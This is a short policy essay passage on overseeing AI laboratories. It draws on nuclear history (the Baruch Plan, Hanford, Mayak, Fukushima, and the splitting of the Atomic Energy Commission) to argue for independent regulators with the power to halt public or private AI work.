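Sharing votes among members helps less with safety than with fairness, because members who all relied on the laboratory's own safety report would repeat its mistakes. They would need separate teams of experts with full access to the laboratory, and a rule that made it easier to stop a project than to start one.

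In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would have owned or managed all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union refused, partly because the United States would have kept its bombs until the system was running, and the Soviet Union wanted them destroyed first. A country that leads in AI today would face the same demand to give up its advantage first.

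The two governments built their weapons separately instead, and their safety record is poor. In 1949 the American plutonium plant at Hanford deliberately released radioactive iodine over nearby towns in an experiment connected with detecting Soviet plutonium production. Residents learned of it in 1986. In 1957 a waste tank exploded at the Soviet plant at Mayak, and the authorities moved about 10,000 people from their homes but did not publicly admit the accident until 1989. Officials in both countries were racing a rival state rather than seeking profit for shareholders, and secrecy laws kept the people at risk from objecting.

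Private owners hide dangers too, as the company that ran the Fukushima reactors did when it falsified safety records years before the disaster there. But a government can often make a private company answer to a regulator more easily than it can make itself answer to one. Until the mid-1970s, the US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and judged its safety, and Congress split it up largely because those duties conflicted. Private reactors now need a licence from a separate commission, while the Energy Department still oversees safety at most of its own weapons plants. Like a private AI laboratory, a public one would need an independent regulator with the power to stop its work.
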